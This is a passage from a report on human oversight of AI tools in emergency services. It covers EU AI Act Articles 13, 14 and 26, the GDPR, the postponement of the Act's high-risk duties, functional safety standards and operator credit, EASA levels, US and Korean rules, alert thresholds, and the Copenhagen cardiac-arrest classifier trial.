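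Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider may build them into the system where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider might build in a button that cancels a recommended dispatch, or specify that a second person at the call centre reviews certain calls. The provider has to identify both types of measure before the sale.

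Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) They must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies. A call-taker would need to know, for example, that a classifier is less reliable with certain accents.
- (b) They must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since someone can know about the bias and still accept a bad recommendation at the end of a long shift. The clause sets no limit on how often that may happen.
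- (c) They must be able to interpret the output correctly. A call-taker should not mistake "80%" for the patient's chance of survival. The clause mentions interpretation tools as an example of what might help, but doesn't require the model to give reasons.
- (d) They must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal is often the hardest of these. A dispatcher can recall an ambulance, but not the ten minutes it spent driving the wrong way.
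- (e) They must be able to intervene or stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state. Switching off a call classifier leaves call-takers with their usual questions. For software that operates a flood barrier, the provider has to work out which position is safe, and the answer may depend on the tide.

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight. This list covers two of them well, causal power and epistemic access. It includes little on self-control beyond the clause on automation bias, and nothing on fitting intentions, so a call centre could comply and still reward its staff for agreeing with the software.

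The list in Article 14 also doesn't specify how much time an overseer must have, how many alerts one person can handle, or what share of errors people must catch. This flexibility is sensible in a law that covers both exam marking and electricity grids, but it gives providers of dispatch software little to test their products against.

Article 14(5) sets a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, subject to exceptions for policing and border control. No similar rule applies to emergency calls.

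### What the provider must disclose and the deployer must do

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, and the oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people, such as callers with certain accents.

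None of this rules out an opaque model. Providers have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose system can't do this has nothing to describe. Article 13 ties being "sufficiently transparent" to interpreting and using the output, so a model could arguably meet that standard even if nobody can follow its workings. For example, a call-taker may be able to use an alert appropriately if the instructions give its error rates and explain what to do when it appears. The Act therefore does not go nearly as far as Rudin's proposed ban on some opaque models.

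Providers of the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include emergency-call tools, also check their own compliance, because Article 43 does not require an outside body to approve these systems first. The company selling the classifier therefore decides whether call-takers can oversee it effectively, and an authority might not examine that judgement until something has gone wrong.

The deployer's duties are in Article 26. A call centre must:

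- follow the instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
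- tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider and the deployer, but the division will be less clear after an accident. Suppose an emergency call-taker accepts a system's bad recommendation to send no ambulance. If the override button was hidden three menus deep, the fault is largely the provider's. If the button worked but supervisors disciplined people for pressing it, the deployer failed to give its overseers authority. Often both will have contributed, for example when the provider's instructions require a careful review but the call centre has one person handling forty calls an hour. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff when carrying out the provider's oversight measures, so the provider may never learn how many people are doing the job.

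To suspend use, the centre must also be able to work without the software. A centre that has cut staff because the classifier saved time may be unable to switch it off during a heatwave, when drift is most likely.

Article 46 allows civil protection authorities to put a high-risk system into service without prior authorisation when there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life. They must request authorisation during or immediately after its use, and stop using it at once if the approving authority refuses. That authority may approve the system only if it meets the Act's technical requirements, including those on human oversight in Article 14, which still apply in an emergency.

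### How the GDPR differs

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, addressed human involvement years before the AI Act. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. For emergency services, legal authorisation is the realistic exception, and decisions based on health data face further restrictions.

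If call-takers really do decide whether to send an ambulance, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. The AI Act still applies because the software classifies emergency calls. The Act requires that the people who take part in the decision be able to do so effectively.

Data protection authorities have advised that token human involvement does not satisfy the GDPR's test, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a prompt to divert a caller could count as the decision if call-takers almost always followed it. Nobody seems to have tested this argument on emergency calls.

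Article 22 is also a poor fit for emergencies because it protects individuals by letting them object. Under some of its exceptions, people can demand human intervention and contest the outcome. That may help someone who has been refused a loan, but it comes too late for someone who needed an ambulance urgently. The article also does not apply when a model endangers people without making a decision about any of them, such as by mismanaging pressure in a water network. The AI Act suits both cases better because it requires oversight to be built in beforehand.

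### Whether the Act forbids full automation

In a December 2025 report, SAPEA, a consortium of European academies that provides scientific advice to the European Commission, interprets Article 14 as forbidding full automation of high-risk tasks. If this is right, no European emergency service could lawfully let software dispatch a fire engine without human involvement.

The Act's text supports this reading. People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use and to override its output "in any particular situation". If software dispatches crews at night with nobody watching, nobody can override its output. Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign people to oversee the system.

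The Act does not require a person to approve each output. Oversight must be commensurate with the system's "level of autonomy", which implies that the law allows some autonomy. Legislators explicitly required people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for biometric identification systems, which suggests that they did not intend this as a general rule.

The Commission's examples fit this interpretation. Its high-risk wildfire tool may automatically trigger the dispatch of emergency services, and its traffic system adjusts the lights without waiting for a person. The Commission also points out that classifying a system as high-risk does not prohibit its use. This evidence is not conclusive, since guidelines on classification don't settle what Article 14 requires, but it would be strange for the Commission to use a system that could never comply as an example of a regulated one.

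SAPEA's reading is therefore right if "full automation" means that no one oversees the system, but too strict if it means that no one approves each decision. The Act permits a human on the loop, such as a dispatcher who can recall a fire engine the software has sent, provided the dispatcher has enough time and information to do so.

It is unclear whether the Act permits systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene. The answer may depend on how to read the requirement that people can oversee systems during "the period in which they are in use". If the period is the moment of each decision, such systems do not comply. If it is the months or years in service, it might be enough for a supervisor to review the logs every week and be able to shut the system down. The second reading is more plausible for a device that closes a gas valve within milliseconds, because waiting for a person would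 make it more dangerous. It is much less plausible for dispatch, where a person has at least a few seconds to object and removing that chance has little benefit.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which came into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components under Article 6(1). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

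An emergency tool's compliance date may depend on whether it is also a medical device. The Commission's draft places devices that meet the conditions of Article 6(1) under that article, even if they also classify emergency calls. Software that estimates the probability of cardiac arrest might therefore have eight more months to comply than software that only ranks calls by urgency.

EU legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Without either, providers would have had to guess what "effective" oversight meant, and different countries might have judged the same product differently. A small ambulance service could have paid for a compliant tool in 2026, then paid again when the standard required something else.

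The argument against the delay is that dispatch tools are already in use, so callers will go another sixteen months without the protection of Article 14. The delay also lets more systems avoid Article 14 for longer. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one lawfully sold unit is enough to extend the exemption to later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which limits the problem for most emergency services. But they could still use a dispatch tool that goes on sale in November 2027 for almost three years before it has to comply.

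This exemption is especially awkward for machine learning because retraining may alter every weight in a model while its purpose, interface and architecture stay the same. The amendment does not make clear whether that counts as a significant change in design. Providers would have a reason to avoid updating an ageing model that needs it if retraining counts, but if it doesn't, they could replace everything the model has learned and still claim that it is the old system.

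The lack of standards is a stronger reason to delay providers' duties than deployers' duties. A provider needs to know how to test an override function before certifying it, but a call centre can name its overseers, give them authority over the software and keep the logs without a European standard. Legislators could have let deployers' duties begin on time, although deployers would then have had to manage without the instructions that Article 13 requires from providers.

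The amendment also weakened Article 4, which already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but now only have to take measures to support its development. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the "necessary competence" under Article 26, but only from the postponed dates.

### The draft standard on human oversight

Companies do not have to follow European standards, but if the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Such a standard could supply the tests for Article 14 that the law lacks.

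In 2025, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), still listed logging, transparency and human oversight together as Part 1 of the draft standard, prEN 18229-1. The European committee has since split that part. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 1 now covers only logging. It went out for comment in May 2026 and is listed for publication on 30 May 2027. Human oversight has moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards body published that draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). No outcome seems to be public yet.

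DIN has published the draft's table of contents, which shows how the committee has tried to make Article 14 more concrete. It lists clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on testing for automation bias, where the Act requires only awareness of it. Overseers get separate functions to disregard, override and reverse an output and to bring the system to a safe state. The committee divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. One clause is headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the committee evidently expects some high-risk systems to act before anyone can stop them. That counts against the strict reading of Article 14, although a standards committee cannot decide what the law permits.

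To finish in time, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) also decided that a delayed draft can skip the usual formal vote if the national members respond favourably during the comment period. Any comments would then be held for the next version. If a fire service pointed out this autumn that the reaction times were unrealistic for a dispatch room, the first edition could still appear without the correction, and providers would design their products to follow that edition.

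## How safety standards and other rules treat the human safeguard

The EU AI Act requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but it does not quantify how much safer an overseer makes a system. Engineers who protect refineries and chemical plants have needed such a figure for decades because they must show that their safeguards together reduce risk enough. They usually assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail about one time in ten, and their standards set demanding requirements for claiming a lower failure rate.

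### Layers of protection

The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes the main standards in this field. IEC (2022) defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs, as when a cut-off valve closes because a tank is full. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries, such as oil refining. Neither covers emergency call centres, but their method suits any hazard with several safeguards against it.

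Engineers first estimate how often a hazardous event would happen without safeguards, and decide how often they can tolerate it. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives the risk reduction they need. They then split that reduction among layers of protection. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, which is how often it fails when it is needed. A layer that fails one time in ten reduces the risk tenfold.

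Suppose that faults in the filling controls would make a petrol tank overflow once every ten years, and the company can tolerate one overflow in 10,000 years. It needs a thousandfold reduction. An operator who closes a valve when an alarm sounds might supply a factor of ten, and an automatic cut-off that fails once in a hundred demands supplies the other hundred:

0.1 overflows a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overflows a year

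The standards grade automatic safeguards by safety integrity level, or SIL. SIL 1 begins at a tenfold reduction in risk, and each level above it is ten times more demanding, up to SIL 4. The standards don't credit any single safeguard with more than a 100,000-fold reduction, even if its components look reliable enough on paper. The committee presumed that design mistakes and shared causes of failure would prevent a safeguard from doing better, according to the guidelines to the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 (available in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety*, 2008).

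The basic guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004) ranks all of this below removing the hazard, as Johnsen and Park do. For example, using a smaller tank or placing it further from the nearest houses reduces the danger without relying on anyone to hear an alarm.

### The credit for a human response

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats an operator who has to act as part of the safety system, so a missed alarm is a system failure, just as a stuck valve is. According to HSE's *Control systems*, designers typically assume that the operator of a well-designed system fails to take the right action one in ten times that action is needed. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps them under review, may at best reduce this to one in a hundred.

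The 2003 guidelines let a company claim up to a tenfold reduction in risk for an alarm and the operator's response without following IEC 61511. To claim more, it must design the whole chain to the standard, including the sensor, the alarm display, the human response and the valve. Ten is therefore not an absolute limit on what people can do. EEMUA, an association of engineering firms and equipment users, uses the same limit in its definition of a *Safety Related Alarm* and requires at least safety integrity level (SIL) 1 for any larger claim.

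That distinction has remained through revision. The edition of IEC 61511 on sale in 2026 dates from 2016, with an amendment from 2017 (IEC, 2026). HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in December 2020, still separates alarms that reduce risk by a factor of up to ten from those that reduce it by more.

The credit comes with conditions:

- The company must write down the required response, train operators in it and make sure they have enough time to carry it out.
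- The alarm needs its own sensor. It must not share one with the automatic safeguard behind it, or with any controls whose failure would set off that safeguard.
- For claims above tenfold, HSE's *Control systems* adds that the response must be "simple, obvious and invariant". The alarm must stay on view for as long as it is active, and the company must state the workload and performance it expects of operators and verify both.

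The one-in-ten figure is more a convention than a measurement. HSE describes it as an assumption and, in its 2020 guidance, declines to tell companies what reliability to assign to an operator. HSE also warns there that formal methods for calculating human reliability need expert users and are easy to get wrong. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asked whether companies that claim the credit do enough to ensure that the response has a 90% chance of success. Some engineers want to claim a larger credit, and an article from the International Society of Automation, ISA (2016), describes the argument that separate sensors, a dedicated alarm panel and a controller certified to SIL 3 could justify one. Better equipment does not make the person at the panel more reliable, however, and the article adds that many designers are uncomfortable with the larger credit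 and have reason to be.

Responding to a refinery alarm is also easier than overseeing a model. The operator learns that the tank is nearly full and closes the valve, and the right response is the same every time. A call-taker who oversees a classifier has to decide whether to accept its output, and no second alarm sounds when the classifier is wrong. If it misses a cardiac arrest, the call-taker sees no alert. A call centre therefore cannot assume from the one-in-ten figure that its staff catch nine in ten of the model's errors, and would have to measure how many they catch.

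### When the model and the reviewer fail together

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently. The 2003 guidelines give the example of a safety system that fails about once in 3,300 demands. Multiplying the figures for two such systems gives a risk reduction factor of about ten million, which the guidelines call incorrect because both systems may use similar technology, follow the same mistaken specification, or have the same maintenance technician, and lightning can disable both at once.

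The petrol tank shows how much this can matter. If the alarm takes its reading from the same level gauge as the filling controls, a stuck gauge causes the overflow and also keeps the alarm silent. Say that half of all control faults are stuck gauges. In those cases the operator adds nothing, and only the automatic cut-off remains:

(0.05 × 1 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.00055 overflows a year

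That is five and a half times the tolerable frequency, although every component is as reliable as before and the operator is just as attentive.

The same arithmetic applies to a person who reviews a model's output. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer misses 10% of its errors, with the two failing independently, 0.5% of cases (0.05 × 0.10) end with an uncaught error. If the reviewer relies on the same data as the model and misses half of its errors, the figure rises to 2.5% (0.05 × 0.50).

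| How the reviewer works | Share of the model's errors missed | Errors that get through in 10,000 cases | Reduction from the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails independently of the model | 10% | 50 | Tenfold |
| Relies on the same data | 50% | 250 | Twofold |
| Approves everything | 100% | 500 | None |

The important number is the reviewer's miss rate on the errors this model makes. A centre could easily measure something else, for instance by planting random mistakes in old cases and counting how many its staff find. Even careful staff might find 90% of those and still miss half of the model's real errors. If they miss one in ten ordinary errors and every error that comes from the shared data, their overall miss rate reaches 50% when the shared data account for four in nine of the model's errors.

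If debris blocks a river gauge, the gauge could keep showing a low level, and a flood-forecasting model that relies on it could wrongly predict that a town will stay dry. The duty officer would not catch the error by checking the prediction against the river chart, because the chart uses the same gauge.

A readable model could make the same error, but the officer could see that the forecast depended almost entirely on one gauge and would know to phone someone near the river. With an opaque model, the officer can't tell from the model which evidence to check and will naturally turn to the nearest screen, which often shows data the model has already used. The model's confidence score doesn't help much, since it comes from the same readings. Automation bias can add to the problem, because a reviewer who sees the model's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it.

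Opacity also hinders the engineers' usual remedy, which is to analyse how each layer could fail and whether one cause could disable several of them, as the 2003 guidelines recommend. Engineers can list the ways a valve or a gauge fails. They can also list some inputs that would mislead a learned classifier, such as a bad phone line, but they can't find the rest by reading its weights. They may not discover that the model and the call-takers both struggle with a particular kind of call until people have been harmed.

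The dependence is hard to measure directly. At an error rate of 5%, a centre needs about 2,000 cases to find 100 model errors, and someone has to establish what happened in all of them. A busy ambulance service could collect that many cases, but a dam operator could not. If reviewers missed ten of the 100 errors, their true miss rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

The routine log records an override when a reviewer disagrees with the model, but it does not distinguish an error that both missed from a correct output that the reviewer accepted. A centre that estimates its safety from overrides will therefore undercount the errors that reviewers miss. To find those errors, it has to follow up a sample of the cases in which the reviewer and the model agreed.

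The 2003 guidelines favour reducing dependence by design over allowing for it in the calculation. They suggest pairing a complex software-based safety system with one built from simple relays, because the two have less in common. Similarly, a call centre could keep a short hand-written rule alongside the classifier, so that any patient who is unconscious and not breathing normally goes to the top of the queue whatever the model's score.

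The reviewer can also be made more independent. Call-takers in Copenhagen could catch errors in the transcript because they heard the caller, while the classifier had only the transcript. But both depended on the caller's description, and callers often mistake the gasps that follow a cardiac arrest for breathing. On those calls, the call-taker and the model are both likely to be wrong unless the call-taker knows to ask what the breathing sounds like.

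### Extending functional safety to machine learning

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and its software requirements assume that engineers write a specification and then build to it. International committees have begun to address learned software in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report offers guidance and sets no binding requirements. When it came out, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade its use.

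TR 5469 sorts AI by what it does in the system and by how well engineers can check it. The usage level describes the role:

- Level A is AI inside the running safety system. A1 means that it could make automated decisions, and A2 that it could not, for example because it only helps with diagnosis.
- Level B is AI that engineers use only while developing the safety system. B1 and B2 make the same distinction about decisions.
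- Level C is AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the safety system has to act.
- Level D is AI that cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have isolated it.

The technology class describes how far existing methods can assure the AI. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps. No known methods reduce the risk of Class III technology enough, so engineers have no accepted way to use it in a safety system at levels A to C. At level D they may use any class, because the other safeguards don't depend on the AI. Deep-learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III.

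TR 5469 says that a person can act as the "supervisor" who approves a system's decisions or intervenes in critical situations, and that a simulation can help by showing what each choice would lead to. But it warns that a human in the loop sometimes fails to reduce the risk to a suitable level and can add new risks. It gives the example of a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road, can't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes control.

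In that example the car was right, and its opacity led the human safeguard to cause the danger. The simple layer calculation leaves this possibility out because it assumes a reviewer can only catch an error or miss it. If the reviewer in the earlier example also overrides 1% of the model's correct outputs, that creates errors in another 0.95% of cases, nearly twice the 0.5% that the reviewer missed.

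Designers can avoid relying on either the model or the operator as the last safeguard. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that helps operators understand how hydrogen would spread in an enclosed space. Its designers place it at usage level D because a separate emergency shutdown system, built on conventional safety logic, performs the safety function. The shutdown system should still work even if the operator believes a wrong prediction.

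That classification holds only while the plant does not count the operator's response as a protection layer. If the plant claimed a tenfold risk reduction because operators would act on the prediction, the model would become part of a safety function, and level D would no longer fit. A similar change could happen in an ambulance service. A classifier that only adds a prompt to the usual questions might qualify as level C. But if managers shortened the questions because the classifier catches most cardiac arrests, the service would then depend on it, even though the software had not changed.

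The National Academies found that medicine commonly uses machine learning to advise a practitioner who stays responsible for the patient. They judged this inconsistent with many approaches to safety-critical systems, which expect developers to assure compliance without human intervention and to demonstrate it before deployment. That expectation is reasonable for a plant with a shutdown valve, but emergency services often have no equivalent, since no conventional device can recognise a cardiac arrest over the phone. The call-taker is the main safeguard, so the service has to find out how well call-takers perform that role.

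A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will build on TR 5469 and add actual requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI tools for designing safety functions, according to DIN's catalogue entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*. This published scope does not mention human supervisors. The specification isn't finished. Comments on the draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October.

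This matters for IEC 61508 because its third edition will rely on the specification. According to the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the new edition would cover Class I software directly, but Class II only in combination with the extra requirements in TS 22440. The scope also states that a person can form part of a safety-related system, but that the standard doesn't consider the related human factors in detail. So an engineer could count an overseer as part of the system and find little in the standard on how to design for one.

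The final vote on the first part of the new edition closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's summary of the changes (IEC, 2026) limits the new human-factors requirements to hazard and risk analysis, but also promises more detailed requirements on people's competence. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition needs TS 22440 for Class II models, but TS 22440 could be published later.

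### Aviation's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI applications by how they divide the work and authority between the system and its user. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes three levels:

| EASA level | What the AI does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Gathers or analyses information (1A) or supports a decision (1B) | Decides and acts |
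| 2A | Carries out decisions at the user's direction | Directs, monitors and can override |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Supervises and shares authority |
| 3A | Decides and acts on its own | Steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts on its own | None during operation |

Dispatch tools could use a similar scale. Copenhagen's alert would be at 1B, because it advised a call-taker who then decided what to do. Software that sent ambulances by itself while a dispatcher watched would be closer to 2B, and if the dispatcher looked only at cases the software flagged, it would be at 3A. Each step leaves the person with less to do. At 3A the safeguard depends on the software flagging the cases that need review, which an opaque model won't do when it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

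EASA's concept paper covers levels 1 and 2 and leaves level 3 for later work. Besides formal authority, users need explanations that suit the task and arrive in time to be useful. For level 2, the paper adds objectives on how the person and the system communicate and keep a shared picture of the situation. These provisions are more specific than the EU AI Act's requirement that people be able to interpret an output, but they don't translate into a number, such as a tenfold reduction, that an engineer could enter in a safety calculation.

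EASA began to turn this guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it published in November 2025 and opened to comment until February 2026. The proposal sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering human factors, technical assurance and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic management. The EU AI Act leaves most aviation products to aviation law, so these rules are meant to apply the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. As a proposal, the notice does not bind manufacturers or airlines.

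### Rules in the United States and South Korea

The US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to govern how federal agencies use AI. It classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when used for safety-critical functions in emergency services, dams and electrical grids. If the Federal Emergency Management Agency used a model to decide which damaged districts rescuers should search first, it would almost certainly have to treat the model as high-impact.

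Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact and monitor it afterwards. Its operators need periodic training, specific to the system, that equips them to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. Agencies must also provide human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". Where practicable, the system needs a fail-safe that limits the risk of significant harm.

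The memorandum took effect when it was issued and gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to adopt these minimum practices. Agencies are supposed to stop using any high-impact system that does not meet them. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. An agency could make that argument most easily during a hurricane, when staff are tired and the model's inputs are likely to be unusual. The memorandum also covers only federal agencies, so it does not directly protect callers to a city's 911 centre, such as Seattle's.

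South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies mainly to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. It defines high-impact AI as systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in certain fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities and transport. Unlike the EU's rules, the Act does not list emergency calls separately, so a dispatch tool would have to qualify as high-impact through another field, such as health care or decisions by public bodies.

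Article 34 requires a business that provides high-impact AI to have people manage and supervise it. The business must also have a risk-management plan, take measures to protect users, and document what it has done about safety. As far as is technically feasible, it must be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them. This addresses opacity more than M-25-21 does, but the feasibility qualification could exempt the models that are hardest to explain.

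Both rules leave the overseer's job largely undefined. M-25-21 is more specific about training, while the Korean Act puts more emphasis on what the business must be able to explain. Neither specifies what share of errors overseers must catch, or requires anyone to check whether overseers rely on the same data as the model. A FEMA analyst who reviewed a damage map using only the satellite images the model had used could satisfy the memorandum's wording and still miss damage on streets hidden by cloud.

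South Korea's government promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars. M-25-21 carries no fines, only a duty to stop using a system that does not meet its requirements.

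## Alerts, thresholds and false alarms

The Copenhagen software produced a new probability of cardiac arrest every second. Call-takers could not watch that number while questioning a caller, so someone had to choose the probability at which the software would alert them. That threshold determines how many arrests the software flags and how many false alarms it raises. False alarms, in turn, affect how seriously call-takers treat later alerts.

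### From a probability to an alert

The right threshold depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let p be the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, such as sending a physician to someone who has fainted, and M the cost of missing an arrest. If the software raises an alert, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because the alert is false with probability 1 − p. If the software stays silent, the expected cost is p × M. Alerting is the better choice when

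(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the software should alert when the probability of a real problem exceeds 10%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. At a threshold that low, most alerts may well be false even though the developers have done nothing wrong.

The formula depends on accurate probabilities. A 10% threshold is right only if about ten in every hundred calls scored at 10% are arrests, and Lee and colleagues found that none of the 11 model-development studies in their review had checked this. The formula also assumes that the alert alone determines what happens next. In practice, call-takers recognise most arrests without help, so many correct alerts change nothing, and call-takers can dismiss a false alert after a glance. Software that checks every second can also wait for the caller's next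 answer, an option the formula leaves out.

The harm from false alarms also varies with demand. Sending an ambulance unnecessarily does little harm on a quiet morning when ten are free, but during a heatwave it may take the last one from somebody else. A centre that sets one threshold for average conditions will therefore have the wrong threshold on its worst days.

In Copenhagen, the project team favoured sensitivity, the share of real cardiac arrests that the software flags, because they considered a missed arrest much more harmful than a false alarm. But *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) found no justification for the balance they chose. Two of the researchers behind the software took part in that assessment, so the gap is unlikely to be a misunderstanding by outsiders. Unless the team states how many wasted responses it would accept to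 avoid one missed arrest, a medical director has nothing to check the threshold against.

Signal detection theory describes the same trade-off in terms of overlapping scores. Cardiac arrests tend to score higher than other calls, but the scores overlap because a caller may describe a faint and an arrest in the same words. Lowering the threshold catches more arrests but also flags more faints, and raising it does the reverse. Only better information or a better model reduces the overlap. Sensitivity alone is therefore a poor measure of a detector, since flagging every call would give 100% sensitivity.

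### Why most of the alerts were false

During the Copenhagen trial the software processed 169,049 calls, and 1,110 of them, about one in 150, concerned cardiac arrests that counted for the analysis. Blomberg and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%, meaning that the software correctly left 97.4% of the other calls unflagged. The number of false alarms follows from those figures:

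- Correct alerts: 0.85 × 1,110 ≈ 944
- False alerts: 0.026 × 167,939 ≈ 4,366
- Positive predictive value: 944 / (944 + 4,366) ≈ 18%

Fewer than one alert in five was real, because a small error rate applied to 168,000 calls outweighs a high success rate applied to 1,110. Call-takers made the opposite trade:

| | Software | Call-takers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
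| Arrests found, of 1,110 | about 944 | about 860 |
| False alarms | about 4,366 | about 672 |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

A false-alarm rate of 2.6% is more than six times a rate of 0.4%, even though the two specificities differ by only 2.2 percentage points. The software would have needed a specificity of about 99.4% for half of its alerts to be real at the same sensitivity.

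The same classifier would have a positive predictive value of 78% if one call in ten were a cardiac arrest, and 3% if one in a thousand were. A centre therefore can't predict its false-alarm burden from a provider's sensitivity and specificity without knowing how common the event is among its own calls. Disaster services usually watch for events rarer than cardiac arrests. If a hundred wildfire cameras each sent one picture a minute to a classifier with a specificity of 99.9%, the lookouts would receive about 144 false alarms a day, and on most days there would be no real fire.

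Signal detection theory also allows a fairer comparison between the software and the call-takers. Its usual index, d′, measures how many standard deviations separate cases from non-cases, regardless of the threshold. If cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal width, the rates in the table give a d′ of about 3.0 for the software and 3.4 for the call-takers. An earlier study, *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019), ran the software on 108,607 recorded calls from 2014, and its figures give a d′ of about 2.9 for both.

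The bell-curve assumption is doubtful for events this rare, and call-takers in the trial saw some of the alerts, so these numbers are rough. Still, they suggest that the software found more arrests mainly because its threshold was looser, not because it was better at telling an arrest from a faint. Call-takers told to act on weaker suspicions might have found more arrests too.

### The Copenhagen trial

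In the 2019 study, the software recognised 84.1% of the cardiac arrests in recorded calls, compared with 72.5% for call-takers, and took a median of 44 seconds, compared with their 54. Blomberg and colleagues then tested whether live alerts would help. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019 and included all call-takers at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which covers 1.8 million people and answers about 130,000 emergency calls a year.

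Whenever the probability passed the threshold on an eligible call, a random number generator determined whether the software displayed or suppressed the alert. The software flagged 5,847 calls. Of the 5,242 that entered the trial, it displayed the alert on 2,581 and suppressed it on 2,661. Call-takers could not tell which group a call was in. A screen without an alert might mean that the probability had not passed the threshold, that the software had suppressed an alert, or that the server was down.

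The researchers then looked up each patient in the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. They removed 4,283 false alerts and another 305 calls, including repeat calls and cases where an ambulance crew had witnessed the arrest or someone had begun resuscitation before dialling. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert displayed (318 arrests) | Alert suppressed (336 arrests) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
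| Call-taker recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | .15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes | .90 |
| Call-taker began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | .47 |

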